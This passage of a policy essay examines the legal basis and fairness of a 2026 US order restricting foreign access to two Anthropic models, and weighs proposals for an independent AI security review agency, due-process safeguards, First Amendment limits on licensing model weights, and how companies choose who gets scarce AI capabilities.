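The American order that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models does badly on all three questions. Its legal authority was uncertain. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) notes that the customer who sued also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, which requires agencies to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The doctrine was central when the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February 2026.

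The government also published no criteria for restricting a model, so other developers could not tell which of Anthropic's actions they should avoid. Rozenshtein calls the order a "standardless export letter". The think tank Third Way warns in *Check Before Launch* that politicised decisions may even let more dangerous models reach the market. A well-connected developer might escape a restriction that a less favoured one would face.

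The letter gave few reasons, and Third Way says the administration also did not explain why it later lifted the restrictions or what had made the models safe. Rasser says the affair began when Amazon's chief executive passed his researchers' findings to the Treasury secretary. Rasser objects that a competitor's private report led to a shutdown without independent validation or a public written record. Amazon also invests in Anthropic, so it may not have acted as a competitor, but an independent check would have been useful whatever its motive.

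American export law makes decisions difficult to challenge even in ordinary cases. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the general law that people use to challenge federal agencies in court. An exporter can appeal within the Commerce Department, and a company on the Entity List can ask officials to remove it. But the seller normally applies for the licence, so if officials refuse it, the foreign buyer often has no formal part in the case, even though the buyer may know most about the intended use.

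### A proposed agency for reviewing models

Rasser wants Congress to create an independent agency for AI security reviews, built around the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress would also have to give the government a specific emergency power over AI models. Rasser treats the agency and the power as separate needs, because officials would resort to unsuitable laws if they lacked the power, and could issue arbitrary orders if they had it but no expert findings to guide them.

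The agency would review advanced models for 30 days before release. If someone later reported an urgent danger, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then order temporary measures. After that, it would have 30 days to obtain independent validation and issue a written decision. The government would carry the burden of proof, an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and courts could review the result.

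The remedy would depend on the danger. A narrow bypass of a model's safeguards might call for a software fix and monitoring. A bypass more useful to attackers could justify restricting some customers and keeping better records of use. If people could bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous capability, the agency could limit access until the developer fixed the safeguards. Only an acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

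The proposal might not have ended the June dispute sooner. Amazon's findings reached the government around 11 June, so a 72-hour check would have ended around 14 June and the written decision would have been due in mid-July, after the real order ended on 30 June. The proposal's main benefit would have been a choice of milder remedies. If the agency had judged the bypass narrow, Anthropic could have fixed it while a hospital in Lyon kept using the model.

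The agency would need much more money than the existing center, which has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites proposals for $84 million to $100 million a year. To make the agency harder for companies or politicians to control, he would fund it from taxes rather than industry fees, give its leaders fixed terms and use several competing outside evaluators.

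For allies, Rasser proposes mutual recognition of security evaluations, then common test standards and eventually aligned export controls. A British evaluation could save a company from repeating the same tests in the United States. But even if British evaluators found a model safe, the US government might still withhold it from British customers unless the two governments had also agreed on export controls, which Rasser leaves until last.

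He would start with the ten members of an existing network for AI evaluation and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan because of their chip industries and growing AI abilities. Pakistan or Egypt could object to this group, as to the older regimes, that countries with the technology would write rules for those without it. Publishing the entry conditions and letting outsiders comment would partly answer that objection.

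The administration has been developing its own approach less openly. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system whose framework the administration had not published by mid-October. It was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Without seeing the framework, allies could not know how to meet its conditions.

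### Safeguards for licensing model weights

Requiring a licence to publish model weights raises a further problem, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from most government censorship. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though he accepts that it is unclear whether weights count as speech. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) thinks the Supreme Court's rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

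The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the censor to prove that a film was unprotected, decide quickly and get a prompt ruling from a judge. If the same rules applied to model weights, officials could not keep a developer waiting indefinitely while they looked for a reason to refuse.

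Such protections would mainly help developers and users in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the Constitution. A French laboratory that wanted the weights would benefit if the American developer won its case, but it could demand a hearing of its own only if Congress wrote that right into law or the United States promised it in an agreement with France.

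### When officials need speed and secrecy

Defenders of the June order can reply that a government facing a possible cyber weapon has no time for hearings. If someone can use a bypass to attack power stations tonight, 72 hours may be too long. Officials also can't publish full reasons, because a description of the bypass would tell attackers how to use it.

This is a good argument for acting before a hearing, but a much weaker one for never holding a hearing. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint by Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let the government intervene against an imminent threat that existing standards do not cover, subject to prompt review by a judge. Rasser addresses the concern about time by comparing an emergency review to triage. Evaluators would already know the model from its pre-release tests and would only have to check one reported bypass.

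Decisions based on secret evidence can also be open to appeal. The UN Security Council once froze the assets of suspected terrorists without telling them the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU measures against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had not had a fair chance to answer the case against him. The following year the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson to review requests for removal from its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. Kadi came off the list in 2012. An AI developer could argue its case before a judge or reviewer with security clearance. The public would receive a summary, and the technical details would stay secret until a fix was ready.

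A permanent process also has an advantage in a crisis. *The Next Mythos Moments*, by Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), argues that improvised responses will work less well against future AI risks. In June officials had to find a legal power, judge a technical claim and choose a remedy within about a day. They might have acted just as quickly but more precisely if they had done some of that work beforehand.

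### When a company chooses the recipients

AI developers also decide who gets a capability, often before any government does. Anthropic chose the first partners for its Mythos models and refuses to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership. Like most businesses, it can generally choose its customers without a public mandate, within the limits of discrimination and competition law. It may also know more than officials about what its model can do.

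A state has more authority over its own citizens than a company does, because they can vote the government out and usually challenge it in court. That gives the US government little additional authority over a hospital in Lyon, whose staff have no vote in American elections or in Anthropic's decisions. The government can also forbid every American company to supply the hospital, while Anthropic can refuse only its own models. Because a government refusal can be broader, it should require stronger reasons.

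The difference shrinks when one company has a capability that nobody else offers. If Mythos 5 is much better than its rivals at finding software flaws, Anthropic's choice of partners partly determines whose power grid gets repaired first. Early access can also bring political influence. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that companies with early access to the first Mythos model warned about critical infrastructure, and that the administration then took more interest in AI risks.

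Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein that any government power to block models should come with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The same protection would be reasonable when a company controls scarce access. The company could publish its criteria, give refused applicants a reason and let someone outside the sales team reconsider. A utility in Poland or Kenya would then know whether it was refused because of a failed security check, its location or its small size as a customer.
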